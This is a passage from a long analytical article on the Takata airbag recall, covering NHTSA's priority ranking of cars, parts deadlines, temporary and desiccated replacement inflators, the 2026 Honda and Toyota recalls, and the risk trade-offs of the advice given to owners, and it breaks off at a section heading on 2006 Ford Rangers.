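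A shortage was also probably not yet depriving many Florida owners of parts. Honda told NHTSA that November that it had no significant shortage for its repairs, according to Insurance Journal, while carmakers had fixed only about 6 percent of almost 8 million recalled cars. Takata was warning about what would happen if a national recall brought in many more owners at once.

In a second *Testimony of Hiroshi Shimizu* (2014), given to a House subcommittee on December 3, Takata said that any wider recall should proceed in phases, starting with the humid areas. Carmakers can recall every defective car in the country without diverting parts from Florida if they send parts to the highest-risk areas first. Honda announced the same day that it would expand its recall of driver's inflators nationwide.

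Keeping the recall regional caused problems that phasing avoided. Owners outside the region received no recall notice or got conflicting messages, and Representative Jan Schakowsky told the hearing about constituents who were afraid to drive. The region's boundary was also wrong. Another rupture had injured a driver in California, outside the recall zone, and in 2016 NHTSA added California and South Carolina to the hot and humid region.

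### Four priority groups in 2015

The Coordinated Remedy Order of November 2015 applied the phased approach to the whole country. It was the first time NHTSA had used its power to force the industry to speed up a recall, according to Carrier Management (2015). That September the agency had brought the twelve carmakers together for two days to pool their data and agree on the risk factors. Each company then sorted its own cars, and NHTSA checked the results.

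| Priority group | Cars that generally belonged to it | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model year 2008 or older, from the hot and humid region, with a recalled driver's inflator or recalled inflators on both sides | 6 million |
| 2 | All other cars with a recalled driver's inflator; cars from the region with the passenger types that ruptured more often | 11 million |
| 3 | The remaining cars, mostly newer ones with only a passenger inflator under recall | 2 million |
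| 4 | Cars due a second repair after a temporary one | not stated |

The region comprised Alabama, Florida, Georgia, Hawaii, Louisiana, Mississippi, Texas, Puerto Rico and the smaller island territories, though carmakers could add to it. A car counted as coming from the region if it was first sold or ever registered there. For example, the driver's inflator of a 2002–2006 BMW 3 Series was in Group 1 if the car came from the region and in Group 2 otherwise. The driver's inflators of 2001–2003 Honda Accords were in Group 1 regardless of region.

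Registration was a rough measure of exposure. A car that left Florida after a month ranked the same as one that had spent ten years in Miami, even though the propellant is damaged by years of continuous heat and humidity. The order also treated the whole region alike, although in a few cases carmakers released the first parts only to its highest-risk areas. Still, carmakers could get registration records for millions of cars at once, and the rule erred on the side of caution.

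Because each carmaker ranked only its own cars, a Group 2 car of one make could be more dangerous than a Group 1 car of another. A single national ranking could not have moved a Honda part to a more dangerous BMW, because the part would not fit. It could only have helped decide which parts suppliers made first, where carmakers were competing for the same production capacity.

NHTSA drew up the groups before anyone had established why the inflators ruptured, relying on patterns in the known ruptures and in the tests. The laboratories' findings in 2016 confirmed that age and climate were the right factors, so the agency had been right not to wait. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, NHTSA's administrator, Mark Rosekind, said that acting in 2015 had put the recall a year ahead. He was defending his own decision, but the first parts deadline did fall in March 2016, before NHTSA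 announced the cause.

### Three zones and twelve groups

In May 2016, NHTSA used Exponent's work on how fast the propellant degrades to divide the country more finely, into three zones. Zone A is the earlier hot and humid region plus California and South Carolina. Zone B is a middle band that includes Arizona, Illinois, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. Zone C covers the cooler states, from Maine to Washington, along with Alaska, Colorado and Utah. NHTSA's *Takata Recall Expansion* lists the model years recalled in each zone with each of Takata's defect reports.

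| Takata's report due | Zone A | Zone B | Zone C |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 16, 2016 | 2011 and older | 2008 and older | 2004 and older |
| December 31, 2016 | 2012 and older | 2009 and older | 2008 and older |
| December 31, 2017 | 2013 and older | 2010 and older | 2009 and older |
| December 31, 2018 | all remaining | all remaining | all remaining |

NHTSA intended to recall each car before its inflator became dangerous. The schedule left some margin for newer cars but none for older ones. A 2012 car in Zone A was recalled when it was about five years old, and the agency expected inflators there to become dangerous after six to nine years. A 2008 car in Zone A that was first recalled in May 2016 was already about eight years old, and its owner still had to wait for a part.

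NHTSA's *Third Amendment to the Coordinated Remedy Order*, issued that December, divided the enlarged recall into twelve priority groups and set a deadline for carmakers to have parts for each.

| Priority group | Cars | Parts due |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highest risk, recalled May–December 2015 | March 31, 2016 |
| 2 | Second-highest risk, recalled May–December 2015 | September 30, 2016 |
| 3 | Third-highest risk, recalled May–December 2015 | December 31, 2016 |
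| 4 | Highest risk, recalled January–June 2016 | March 31, 2017 |
| 5 | Second-highest risk, recalled January–June 2016 | June 30, 2017 |
| 6 | Third-highest risk, recalled January–June 2016 | September 30, 2017 |
| 7 | Recall due January 2017, at some time registered in Zone A | December 31, 2017 |
| 8 | Recall due January 2017, never registered in Zone A | March 31, 2018 |
| 9 | Recall due January 2018 | June 30, 2018 |
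| 10 | Recall due January 2019 | March 31, 2019 |
| 11 | Second repairs, hot and humid areas | March 31, 2020 |
| 12 | Other second repairs | September 30, 2020 |

A car's group number therefore depended on when its recall began as well as on how dangerous it was. NHTSA noted that Groups 4 and 5 were as urgent as Groups 1 and 2, yet their parts were due nine to twelve months later. Group 4 also came after Group 3, which held the least dangerous of the cars recalled in 2015. By the reasoning of the five-million-car example, Group 4 should have come before Group 3.

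NHTSA's stated reason was continuity with earlier recall plans. A better justification is that many of the newly recalled cars had no approved replacement yet, so repairing a Group 3 car usually didn't delay their repairs. This doesn't hold where the two groups could have used the same part or production line.

Groups 1 to 3 kept the old division into two regions, so a California car from the 2015 recalls did not move up in priority when NHTSA put the state in Zone A. It ranked as a hot-region car only if its maker had already chosen to treat California as a hot region.

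### What the deadlines required

The dates in the table were deadlines for carmakers to have a "sufficient supply" of parts to start repairing each group, and the repairs could follow much later. NHTSA had not said in 2015 how many parts that meant, and some carmakers told the agency they did not know. Others missed the dates and informed NHTSA late or inadequately.

The 2016 amendment still set no number for a "sufficient" supply of parts, but it required an officer of each company to certify the supply under oath by the deadline. The certificate had to give the company's own criteria for "sufficient", the number of parts already at dealers, the number that dealers could get within 48 hours, and the share of unrepaired cars that this second number would cover. It also had to identify the inflator model and its supplier. Within a day of filing, the company had to show owners in NHTSA's online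 lookup tool that parts were available.

Letting each carmaker set its own standard for sufficient stock was sensible, because NHTSA could not measure the right amount in advance. That amount depends on how quickly owners respond and how fast new parts arrive, and carmakers knew more about both than NHTSA did. But a company could choose a low standard and meet it. NHTSA could reduce that risk by comparing the certificates, since every company had to report the same quantities.

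A carmaker that expected to fall short had to submit the sworn extension request described earlier. If it discovered the problem less than 45 days before the deadline, it had two business days to file. It then had to update the request at least 14 days before the deadline. A carmaker with parts to spare could start a group early with NHTSA's approval if this did not reduce the supply for the groups ahead of it.

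NHTSA set separate targets for the repairs themselves. For Groups 1 to 3 the target was to finish by December 31, 2017. From Group 4 on, carmakers had ten quarters from the start of repairs:

| Quarter after repairs begin | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cars repaired | 15% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% | 100% |

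If repairs started on the deadline, Group 4 would be finished at the end of September 2019 and Group 12 at the end of March 2023. Even if a carmaker met every target, the average car would get its new inflator about eleven months after parts became available, assuming repairs proceeded evenly within each quarter.

The targets also gave carmakers a reason to delay, since the ten quarters began only when repairs did. NHTSA therefore forbade them to gain time by waiting to start repairs or obtain parts. A company that started early still kept the later target dates.

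The final target of 100 percent was ambitious. When NHTSA set it, carmakers had repaired about 12.5 million of the 46 million inflators then under recall, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *U.S. DOT Accelerates Replacements of Takata Air Bag Inflators* (2016). NHTSA acknowledged in the amendment that set the target that the carmakers' notices were not bringing in enough owners.

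### The Ford Ranger death of December 2015

The fatal crash of a 2006 Ford Ranger on December 22, 2015, came seven weeks after NHTSA issued its ranking. It happened in Lancaster County, South Carolina, which was then outside the hot and humid region. The pickup was under recall, but only for its passenger inflator, because the driver's inflator type had not ruptured in Takata's 1,900 test firings.

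The inflator should have ranked high on two of the three risk factors, because it was about ten years old and on the driver's side. But it had no rank, because NHTSA and the carmakers ranked only inflators already under recall, not every Takata inflator of the same basic design. A type of inflator was normally recalled after some had ruptured in tests or on the road.

Leaving a car out of the recall is worse than ranking its risk too low. In the example of five million cars, mistakenly putting a tenth of the riskier cars in the low-risk class raises expected ruptures over the 20 months from 37 to 43. Leaving those cars out of the recall raises the figure to about 50, and more ruptures are expected after the last recalled car gets its new part.

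Even 1,900 tests without a rupture could not justify leaving an inflator type out of the recall. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 rupture in 630 deployments, or about eight ruptures a year for every million cars. NHTSA recorded that, by late January 2016, four of 1,995 inflators of another driver's type had ruptured in tests and six more had reached abnormally high pressures. Takata reported both types as defective on the same day. The difference between no ruptures and four is small in samples this large, but before the Ranger crash it had made one type seem safe and the other plainly suspect.

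However, recalling the driver's inflator in 2015 would probably not have saved the driver. Unless an earlier owner had registered the truck in a hot and humid state, it would have been in Group 2, with replacement parts due in September 2016. Even Group 1 parts were not due until three months after the crash. Only a temporary part or a warning to stop driving could have protected him in time.

NHTSA's May 2016 schedule, based on age and zone, included inflator types that had not yet ruptured, which had previously been left out. NHTSA (2016) also issued guidance on when it would change that schedule. By then South Carolina was in Zone A, where a 2006 truck would have been in the first set of recalls.

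## Replacing defective inflators with new ones of the same kind

While they waited for better parts, some carmakers fitted new Takata inflators of the old design. These had the same defect, but would become dangerous only after years of exposure to moisture and heat. Honda and Toyota alone later recalled at least 2.5 million cars to replace them.

### Why NHTSA accepted the old design

In its December 2016 amendment, NHTSA accepted like-for-like parts as an interim remedy because the risk of rupture develops over time. A new inflator is safe when installed and much safer than the old one. NHTSA projected that it would remain safe for six to nine years in the hottest and most humid states and fifteen to twenty in the coolest. Replacing the inflator in a ten-year-old car in Maine in 2015 probably solved the problem for good, because the new part would not become dangerous before 2030, when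 the car would be 25 years old. It could become dangerous sooner if the owner sold the car to someone in a hotter state such as Texas.

The old design was also quick to supply. Engineers had approved it for the car years earlier, so carmakers could skip the long testing that a new design needed.

In the first recalls, Takata and the automakers it supplied blamed factory mistakes, so they considered a correctly made inflator of the same design a complete repair. They came to see it as temporary only when they accepted that the design itself aged badly.

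These parts included "batwing" driver's inflators, named after the shape of their propellant wafers. Honda's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 19V-499* covers cars that had received one of three types of batwing inflator, either in a recall repair or as an ordinary spare part. Honda's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 19V-501* does the same for two types of passenger inflator. TK Global, as Takata was by then called, told NHTSA that the propellant's shape affects how it responds to heat and humidity.

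### When a temporary part is worth a second repair

A temporary inflator removes most of the risk while the owner waits for the final one. The main drawback is that the owner may never return, and the temporary inflator will then age too.

Suppose a million cars have inflators that rupture in 2 percent of deployments. At NHTSA's estimated rate of one deployment a year per 200 cars, these cars would have about 100 ruptures a year. If the final parts are two years away, temporary parts would prevent about 200 ruptures. Now suppose that 20 percent of owners ignore the second recall and drive for three more years after the temporary inflators have become as dangerous as the old ones. Their cars would have about 60 ruptures, so the temporary parts would still prevent about 140 on balance. Apart from the deployment rate, these numbers are hypothetical.

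If old and aged temporary inflators are equally dangerous, the temporary part reduces ruptures when

*w* > *f* × *L*

where *w* is the wait for the final part, *f* the share of owners who never return, and *L* the time they go on driving with an aged temporary part. In the example *fL* is 0.6 years, or about seven months.

Mercedes-Benz was probably right to wait for final parts, because temporary ones would have arrived only four to six weeks sooner. In the example, a head start that short would prevent about ten ruptures but cause 60 later. Ford had better reason to fit temporary driver's inflators in Rangers, because the final part was well over a year away.

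The rule understates the benefit of temporary parts in one respect, because it assumes that everyone who skips the second repair would have come in for a single permanent repair. Some of those owners would have lost patience during the wait and kept the original inflator, which is worse than keeping a temporary replacement.

### The cars called back

NHTSA put cars with like-for-like replacements into Groups 11 and 12, the last in line for repair. That was sensible because these cars had the newest inflators, but it left little margin in the hottest places. An inflator made at the end of 2014 and fitted right away to a car in Miami would become dangerous between the end of 2020 and the end of 2023. A carmaker that met all of NHTSA's targets could still have been replacing the last Group 11 inflators in September 2022.

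Some carmakers started early because they had enough final parts. In December 2018 Toyota recalled about 65,000 cars whose passenger inflators it had already replaced once, this time using inflators from a supplier other than Takata (Fortune, 2018). In June 2019, six months ahead of NHTSA's schedule, Honda recalled about 1.6 million cars, also using parts from other suppliers (Honda, 2019). Only 59 of those cars had never been under a Takata recall before. Toyota's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 19V-741* (2020) covers another large group, which Toyota began recalling in October 2019.

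| Carmaker | Announced or decided | Cars called back | Replacement part at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota | December 2018 | about 65,000 | Like-for-like passenger inflator |
| Honda | March 2019 | about 1.1 million | Desiccated driver's inflator with a manufacturing fault |
| Honda | June 2019 | about 1.6 million | Like-for-like inflator, driver's or passenger's |
| Toyota | October 2019 | 928,220 | Like-for-like inflator, driver's or passenger's |

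The rows add up to about 3.7 million, but some cars may appear twice. A Honda could have had a faulty desiccated inflator on the driver's side and a like-for-like one on the passenger's side, and the two Toyota groups include some of the same models. If the overlap is as large as possible, Honda and Toyota recalled about 2.5 million different cars. Other carmakers add to this total, including Ford with its 70,000 Rangers.

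Fewer cars than that had two repairs, because some owners did not return. Honda had completed 83 percent of its Takata repairs by June 2019. If the same share of owners in the table came back, dealers repaired between 2.1 and 3.1 million Hondas and Toyotas twice. This estimate is rough, since owners who had responded to one recall may have been more willing to respond to another, and some of the Hondas were on the list only because a garage had replaced the whole airbag module for an unrelated reason.

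Such cases also made the cars harder to trace. Honda had to identify them from dealers' warranty claims, repair orders and parts records, which would not show a module that an independent garage had taken from a wrecked car. In 2016 NHTSA found that owners were confused about the recall, and wanted them to be able to find out easily whether their car would need more than one repair.

### Adding a drying agent

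Several carmakers chose desiccated inflators as the final replacement, but the drying agent in them may only delay damage to the propellant. It can hold a limited amount of moisture, and once it is full, further moisture can damage the propellant as before. NHTSA's *Desiccated Air Bag Inflator Rupture* (2021) warned that this can happen within five years in the worst environments.

How long the delay lasts depends on the design. Takata combined its drying agents with two versions of the propellant, called 2004 and 2004L. The older version, 2004, contains sodium bentonite, a clay that absorbs moisture, while 2004L has a binder that absorbs much less, according to Northrop Grumman (2022), the aerospace company that had taken over Orbital ATK. A test of one desiccated design might therefore reveal little about another.

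When NHTSA made its November 2015 agreement with Takata, hardly any desiccated inflators were old enough to show whether they would last. The agency could therefore order their recall if neither Takata nor another credible source had shown by December 31, 2019 that they were safe, or for how long. In 2016 it told Takata to shift its testing to desiccated inflators. It also gave carmakers that used them as final replacements 60 days to submit a joint testing plan with Takata. If a carmaker had sold cars with desiccated inflators, its plan had to include inflators recovered from cars on the road. Carmakers that had them only as original parts had 90 days to explain how they would confirm that the inflators were safe.

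Dealers were thus fitting a part as the final repair up to four years before anyone had to show that it would last. NHTSA complained that some carmakers were reluctant to stop using Takata's ammonium nitrate inflators without adequate research, even though they might have to recall them again. Some also resisted monitoring the desiccated ones. But refusing the parts could delay repairs, as it did for Ford's customers.

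Two groups of desiccated inflators failed before the deadline. In 2017 Takata determined that certain driver's inflators dried with calcium sulfate could rupture after long exposure to moderate humidity and changing temperatures, according to the recall notice in Consumer Recalls USA's *Driver Frontal Air Bag Inflator May Rupture*. This was direct evidence that a drying agent did not guarantee safety, although Takata did not use calcium sulfate in its newer designs.

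The other group consisted of replacements. A desiccated inflator that a dealer had fitted in a 2004 Honda Odyssey ruptured in a crash and injured the driver's arm. Honda traced the failure to mistakes at Takata's factory in Monclova, Mexico, which had let too much moisture into the inflators during assembly, and in March 2019 it recalled the 1.1 million cars in the table. The fault is little evidence of how a correctly made desiccated inflator ages, but it shows the risk of buying replacements from the company whose quality control had already failed.

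### NHTSA's decision of 2020

The most thorough evidence on ageing came from Northrop Grumman, working for a coalition of carmakers. Its October 2019 report included two inflator designs with 2004L propellant. On cautious assumptions, it estimated that these designs would take 16 to 17 years in Miami to reach the point at which 1 percent of inflators would rupture on deployment in the worst 1 percent of the cars with the hottest cabins. That is equivalent to 1 in 10,000 across all the cars with the hottest cabins.

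The oldest such inflators available for study were only about six to ten years old, and none showed the loss of density that precedes a rupture. The forecast therefore relied on a model for later years, which mattered most. Northrop Grumman acknowledged that it could not rule out eventual degradation under the most severe conditions.

In May 2020 NHTSA decided not to require a recall of 56 million desiccated inflators, as Claims Journal (2020) reported. Volkswagen agreed separately to recall 370,000 vehicles with these inflators. NHTSA said the remaining inflators posed no safety risk "in the coming years" and that it would keep monitoring them, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *US Won't Seek Recall of 56M Airbag Inflators*. Safety advocates objected that the agency had relied on the industry's data and done no research of its own.

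The advocates were right about where the data came from, but NHTSA's decision not to recall the 56 million inflators was defensible. A recall would have been nearly as large as the existing one and would have removed parts that had shown no sign of ageing, while millions of cars still had inflators known to kill. NHTSA's answer covered only the near future, which was a weakness because the agency had set out to establish whether the inflators were safe or how long they would stay safe.

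Sixteen months later, in September 2021, the agency returned to the question and opened an investigation into about 30 million vehicles with desiccated inflators. Carmakers had built about 25 million of these vehicles with such inflators, so roughly 5 million older vehicles must have received them as replacements. By then no carmaker had recalled a desiccated replacement because of ageing, and NHTSA knew of no rupture among the inflators outside the existing recalls.

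Northrop Grumman then examined more 2004L inflators. It planned to collect 300 of each of three designs from cars in the hottest zone, scan and dissect all 900, and measure the propellant's density, moisture and burning rate. The company found all three designs in good condition and raised its estimate to between 19 and 21 years. But it left out desiccated inflators with the older 2004 propellant, which were more likely to age badly, because they had not been on the road as long. Carmakers had used some of these inflators as replacements.

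### The recalls of November 2026

On November 20, 2026, Honda and Toyota began recalling desiccated inflators because of ageing. Honda's filing, number 26V-765, covers 810,592 vehicles in the United States. Toyota's, number 26V-748, covers 314,029 there and about 790,000 worldwide.

Neither company knows of a rupture, crash or injury involving these vehicles. Honda said long-term monitoring had revealed potential degradation of the propellant in certain inflators from particular regions. Claims Journal reported that NHTSA described "early evidence of degradation risk" and credited analysis and computer models from independent testing groups. Other carmakers are still testing their own inflators. Honda limited its recall to cars sold or registered in the fourteen states and territories that make up NHTSA's Zone A.

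Here the carmakers measured the ageing and acted before any known rupture, which is how the recalls of 2008 to 2014 should have worked. The recalled Hondas are about 13 or 14 years old, a little under Northrop Grumman's 16 to 17 years, so the timing looks reasonable if their inflator design ages at a similar rate.

The parts, however, are not ready. Honda plans to send owners interim letters from December 18 and a second letter when it has the final remedy, according to ABC News' *Honda recalling more than 810,000 vehicles due to airbag inflator issue* (2026). It has given no date for the parts. Toyota expects its replacements by early 2027 and plans to write to owners on January 11, according to Potter's *Honda And Toyota Recall 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Risk*.

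### Which of these inflators were replacements

The Hondas are being recalled for their original inflators. Every Honda and Acura model and year in the new recall is on NHTSA's 2021 list of cars built with desiccated inflators.

In most of the Toyota models, by contrast, the recalled inflators are replacements. The new recall includes the 2005–2006 Tundra, the 2005–2007 Sequoia and the 2003–2008 Corolla. NHTSA had put the original passenger inflators of the same Tundras and Sequoias, and of the 2003–2007 Corolla, in Group 1 of the earlier recall. Those inflators had no drying agent, but the passenger inflators Toyota is now recalling do have one, so they must have been fitted later, in most cases probably as recall repairs.

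The same is almost certainly true of the roughly 1,100 Lexus SC430s from 2002 to 2010 and the one 2011 Lexus IS250 that Toyota is recalling. The 2016–2017 4Runners and about 9,000 Lexus GX460s from 2017 are less clear. Toyota's 2020 filing covers both models only up to September 2016, which suggests Toyota stopped building them with the old inflators around then. Cars built later probably had desiccated inflators from the start.

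Some older Toyotas may now be due for their third replacement. A Corolla could have received a like-for-like inflator, then one with a drying agent, and then a new part in 2027. The number of cars that have had this sequence of repairs is uncertain because Toyota's second repairs of December 2018 used another supplier's inflators.

### A final repair with an unknown lifespan

Most owners were still better off with the replacements containing desiccant. The old inflators were of a type that had killed people, and the known failures among the replacements came from a manufacturing fault. Ten years of use before a recall is adequate for a temporary part. But calling the replacements final was a mistake, because it meant nobody had to plan for replacing them.

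NHTSA knew roughly how long like-for-like replacements would last, and carmakers had deadlines for obtaining the next part. Nobody set such deadlines for the desiccated replacements, even though the 2015 agreement treated their lifespan as an open question. NHTSA could have accepted them for a fixed period in each zone and extended that period as test results came in.

Toyota could have replaced some of the desiccated inflators much earlier. By December 2018 it had inflators from another supplier for some of the same models, including the 2003–2005 Corolla, and in 2019 it told NHTSA that it had enough final parts to begin the second repairs early. It rightly gave priority to replacing like-for-like inflators, but it left the desiccated ones in place. Owners of those cars now have to wait for parts again.

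## What owners were told to do while they waited

An owner whose car had no replacement part could keep driving it, have the airbag switched off, use a loan car or leave it parked. NHTSA advised most owners to keep driving with the airbag on. In his *Closing Remarks* at a public meeting in October 2015, Rosekind (2015) told owners never to disable a driver's airbag and encouraged them to ask for a loan car, although NHTSA could not order carmakers to provide one. He said that ruptures were uncommon even among the riskiest inflators, but that the odds were still "unacceptably high", and he left it to owners to decide whether they would prefer not to drive.

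This advice was sound for most recalled cars but dangerous for a minority, and in 2015 many owners of those cars had no way of knowing that theirs were different.

### When a defective airbag is worse than none

NHTSA tells owners that a disabled airbag will certainly give no protection, while a recalled one will probably work. This advice compares how often each fails but not how much harm each failure does. A driver whose airbag doesn't inflate still has a seat belt, while an airbag that ruptures can kill someone in a minor crash.

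Let *p* be the chance that an inflator ruptures when the airbag deploys, *d* the chance that a rupture kills the person in front of it, and *b* the amount by which a sound airbag lowers that person's chance of dying in the crash. The defective airbag is worse than none when

*p* × *d* > *b*

We can use NHTSA's figure of one death per ten driver-side ruptures for *d*. The true value may be lower, because the agency is less likely to hear about a rupture that hurts nobody.

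The value of *b* is harder to estimate. In frontal crashes, airbags reduce deaths among drivers by 29 percent and among front passengers aged 13 and over by 32 percent, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group. But these are percentages of the people who would otherwise have died, and most people whose airbag deploys would have survived without it. Using 29 percent as *b* would make even an airbag whose inflator was certain to rupture look safer than no airbag, since *p* × *d* could never exceed 10 percent.

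Dividing the lives that airbags save by the number of deployments gives a rough value for *b*. NHTSA estimated that frontal airbags saved 2,790 lives in 2017, and IIHS cites a later NHTSA estimate of 4,330 for 2019. About 0.5 percent of driver's airbags and 0.25 percent of passenger airbags deploy each year. If some 250 million American vehicles have both, about 1.9 million airbags deploy each year, and *b* is between 0.15 and 0.23 percent. If *d* is 10 percent, switching the airbag off becomes safer once *p* exceeds about 1.5 to 2.3 percent.

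Takata's filings give several values for *p*. Its *Defect Information Report* (2015) on driver's inflators covers the older PSDI type and the related PSDI-4 and PSDI-4K. Its *Defect Information Report* (2015) on the SPI, a passenger type, records 56 ruptures in 5,911 test firings. Across all types, Takata had tested 245,000 inflators by May 2016 and 660 had ruptured, according to Cars.com's *Takata: 1 in Every 371 Inflators Ruptured in Testing* (2016). The table lists these figures with the Florida test results from Orbital ATK's investigation and the rate that NHTSA published in 2016 for the most dangerous Hondas.

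| Inflators | Rupture rate | Deaths from ruptures per 100,000 deployments |
|---|---|---|
| PSDI driver's type, on the road | 0.02% | 2 |
| PSDI-4 and PSDI-4K driver's types, in tests | 0.07% | 7 |
| All Takata inflators tested by May 2016 | 0.27% | 27 |
| SPI passenger type, in tests | 0.95% | 95 |
| Passenger inflators from one car model, Duval County | 1.6% | 160 |
| Passenger inflators from the same model, Miami-Dade County | 8.3% | 830 |
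| Worst 2001–2003 Hondas, in tests | up to 50% | up to 5,000 |

Non-defective airbags save about 150 to 230 lives per 100,000 deployments. At the average rupture rate in tests, Takata's airbags still saved at least five times as many people as they killed, so owners who had them switched off would have been less safe. In the worst Hondas, however, the airbag was more than twenty times as likely to kill the driver as to save them.

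The two Florida rows show why general advice was hard to give. For the same model, the passenger airbag was probably worse than none in Miami-Dade but about as safe as having none in Duval County. The Duval figure is based on only three ruptures. Both figures were calculated as if a rupture were as deadly for a passenger as for a driver, which probably overstates the danger, since NHTSA considered the driver's seat the most dangerous.

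Takata tested a disproportionate number of inflators from humid states, so its test rates overstate the risk to an average car. The road rates probably understate the current risk because they include deployments from when the inflators were new, and because Takata did not hear of every rupture.

An average for a whole type of inflator could also be badly misleading. By May 2015, PSDI inflators had ruptured 59 times in about 258,500 deployments on the road, but none of the 174 that Takata had tested had ruptured. The dangerous 2001–2003 Hondas had PSDI inflators. If Takata had tested only the worst of these, about 87 of the 174 would have ruptured, so its sample can have included few of them, if any.

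In most cars, the danger of a rupture to any one driver over a year was small. At the average rupture rate in tests, about one driver in 740,000 would die from a rupture each year. With the airbag switched off, between one in 130,000 and one in 90,000 would die each year because they lacked its protection. At a rupture rate of 50 percent, the annual risk of dying from a rupture would rise to one in 4,000.

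### Switching off the passenger airbag

In June 2014 Toyota, Honda, Nissan and Mazda told their dealers in Japan to disable passenger airbags and have owners keep the front passenger seat empty. Toyota brought the policy to the United States that October, The Edge Markets reported, when it recalled 247,000 vehicles in hot and humid areas. If a dealer had no replacement part, it would disable the passenger airbag with the owner's agreement and put a warning on the dashboard. Dealers would also hang a tag from the glove box with a warning not to use the seat, according to IBTimes UK's *Toyota Warns Against Using Front Passenger Seats Amid Airbag Recalls*.

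The other carmakers did not immediately do the same. Mazda had no plan to disable airbags in the United States, and Honda was still examining inflators from its earlier recalls before deciding whether to warn people not to sit in the seat.

Toyota could offer to disable the airbag and tag the seat as off limits only on the passenger side, because a passenger can sit in the back and a driver cannot. Leaving the seat empty removes nearly all of the danger, whether or not the airbag is disabled. Disabling it also protects the driver from any fragments that fly across the car. Someone who ignores the tag and sits there is better off without the airbag only if the rupture rate is above about 2 percent. By that standard, Toyota's policy made sense in Miami but was doubtful in Jacksonville, in Duval County.

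On February 23, 2015, Toyota stopped disabling airbags in the United States, four months after it started. Its letter to dealers about the change gave no reason, but the change may have come because more owners could get a new inflator and so no longer needed to have the old one disconnected. A second dealer letter shows that Toyota began offering replacement inflators for its 2003 and 2004 models across ten southern states that same month. Before then, it had offered them only in Florida, Hawaii, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands.

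NHTSA's *Takata Air Bag Recalls FAQs* (2016) advises owners not to ask for their airbags to be disabled and to seek a loan car instead. If a shop did disable a passenger airbag, the agency required the shop to put a sticker on the dashboard warning people not to sit in that seat. Under NHTSA's general rules, a repair shop may fit an on-off switch only if the owner has a letter of authorization from the agency. Approval to deactivate an airbag altogether is harder to get, because nobody can easily turn it back on for a person who needs it.

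Some carmakers later left the airbag on and simply asked owners to keep the front passenger seat empty until the repair. NHTSA told owners to follow such instructions. In most places this policy was better than Toyota's first approach because it required no work by a dealer. Also, if somebody used the seat anyway, or the car was sold before its repair, the passenger still had an airbag that would probably work.

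### Loan cars

A loan car removed the risk of a rupture and still gave the driver a working airbag, so it was the safest way to keep driving. It was also the option owners controlled least. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles told owners they could request one but that dealers did not have to provide it. Kiplinger's *What You Must Know About the Exploding Airbag Recall* said owners had a smaller chance of getting a loan car if only the passenger airbag was under recall, and passed on the advice to "go up the chain" and keep asking.

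Toyota paid dealers up to $35 a day, later $42, to cover an owner's loan car, rental or taxi rides. Anything over three days normally needed approval from a Toyota representative, although dealers could claim for longer when a part was on back order. In July 2017 Toyota added a separate rental procedure under a class-action settlement with owners. Ford and Mazda offered loan cars to owners of certain 2006 pickups.

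Carmakers could not have provided a loan car to every owner. At $35 a day, a loan car costs about $12,800 a year, so covering the 19 million vehicles under recall in November 2015 would have cost more than $240 billion a year. Rental companies also did not have millions of spare cars. For most vehicles, the benefit would have been small. At the average rupture rate in tests, carmakers would have spent about $9 billion on loan cars for each death prevented. For cars with a 50 percent rupture rate, a full year of loan cars would have cost about $50 million per death prevented. That is still high, but it excludes nonfatal injuries from ruptures, which outnumber deaths by about nine to one on the driver's side.

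It would therefore have made sense to reserve loan cars for owners of the most dangerous vehicles. But most carmakers lent cars to owners who asked, which favored the well informed and persistent. NHTSA had already ranked the cars to decide who got parts first, and carmakers could have used a similar ranking for loans. The top priority group, with about 6 million cars, would have been too broad, but a carmaker could have started with its oldest cars in southern Florida.

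### Selling cars that dealers could not repair

Dealers faced the same shortage with the used cars on their lots. AutoNation, a large American dealer group, had a policy of not selling used vehicles with unrepaired recalls. In late 2016 it abandoned the policy, citing the lack of Takata parts, as Meier (2016) reported in *NHTSA Aims to Speed Up Takata Airbag Repairs*.

A dealer can afford to hold recalled cars until they are repaired if the repair takes a few days. When the part may be a year away, the dealer has to store a car that loses value every month, or stop accepting such cars in part exchange. AutoNation's reversal probably put few extra defective cars on the road, because owners the company turned away could have sold to somebody else. But it removed one of the few points at which a company checked a used car for recalls and held it until it was safe. The buyer now had to wait for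 the part, and the carmaker might not have the buyer's address.

Under a Toyota letter last updated in April 2020, dealers could sell an unrepaired used car when parts were unavailable, provided they told the buyer about the recall. The buyer filled in a form with contact details so that Toyota or the dealer could get in touch when the part arrived. Dealers could not sell such a car under Toyota's certified used-car program. For cars from the hot and humid areas, Toyota's January 2024 letter requires dealers to make the repair before handing over the car. Toyota had parts by then, so the stricter rule was little burden on dealers.

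### The Hondas that nobody should have been driving

In June 2016 NHTSA told owners of certain 2001–2003 Hondas and Acuras to stop driving them, except to take them to a dealer for repair (NHTSA, 2016). After reports of new ruptures, the agency had directed Takata to run further tests on inflators from these cars, and up to half of the inflators burst. They had a manufacturing fault that long exposure to humidity made much worse. Eight of the ten people known to have died from Takata ruptures in the United States had been in these cars.

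The rate of 50 percent cannot have applied to the whole group. About 313,000 of the cars were still unrepaired. If the airbags had deployed in half a percent of them each year, there would have been roughly 1,570 deployments, and if half of those had ended in a rupture, nearly 80 drivers would have died every year. Eight had died in all the years up to then. Most of the cars must have had a rupture risk far below the worst test result, but the owner of an old Civic in Florida could not tell whether that car was one of the exceptions.

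Parts for these Hondas were available immediately, so an owner who obeyed the warning might lose the car for a day or two. That makes the warning easy to justify even for cars near the average. It also raises the question of why the warning took so long. Honda had recalled all of these cars between 2008 and 2011, and most of the known deaths had already occurred in this group when Rosekind gave his general advice in October 2015. He told owners that airbags, even the riskiest, "deploy correctly more often than not", which was barely true for the worst of these Hondas. NHTSA did not yet have the test results, but it could have ordered the tests sooner.

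### The 2006 Ford Rangers

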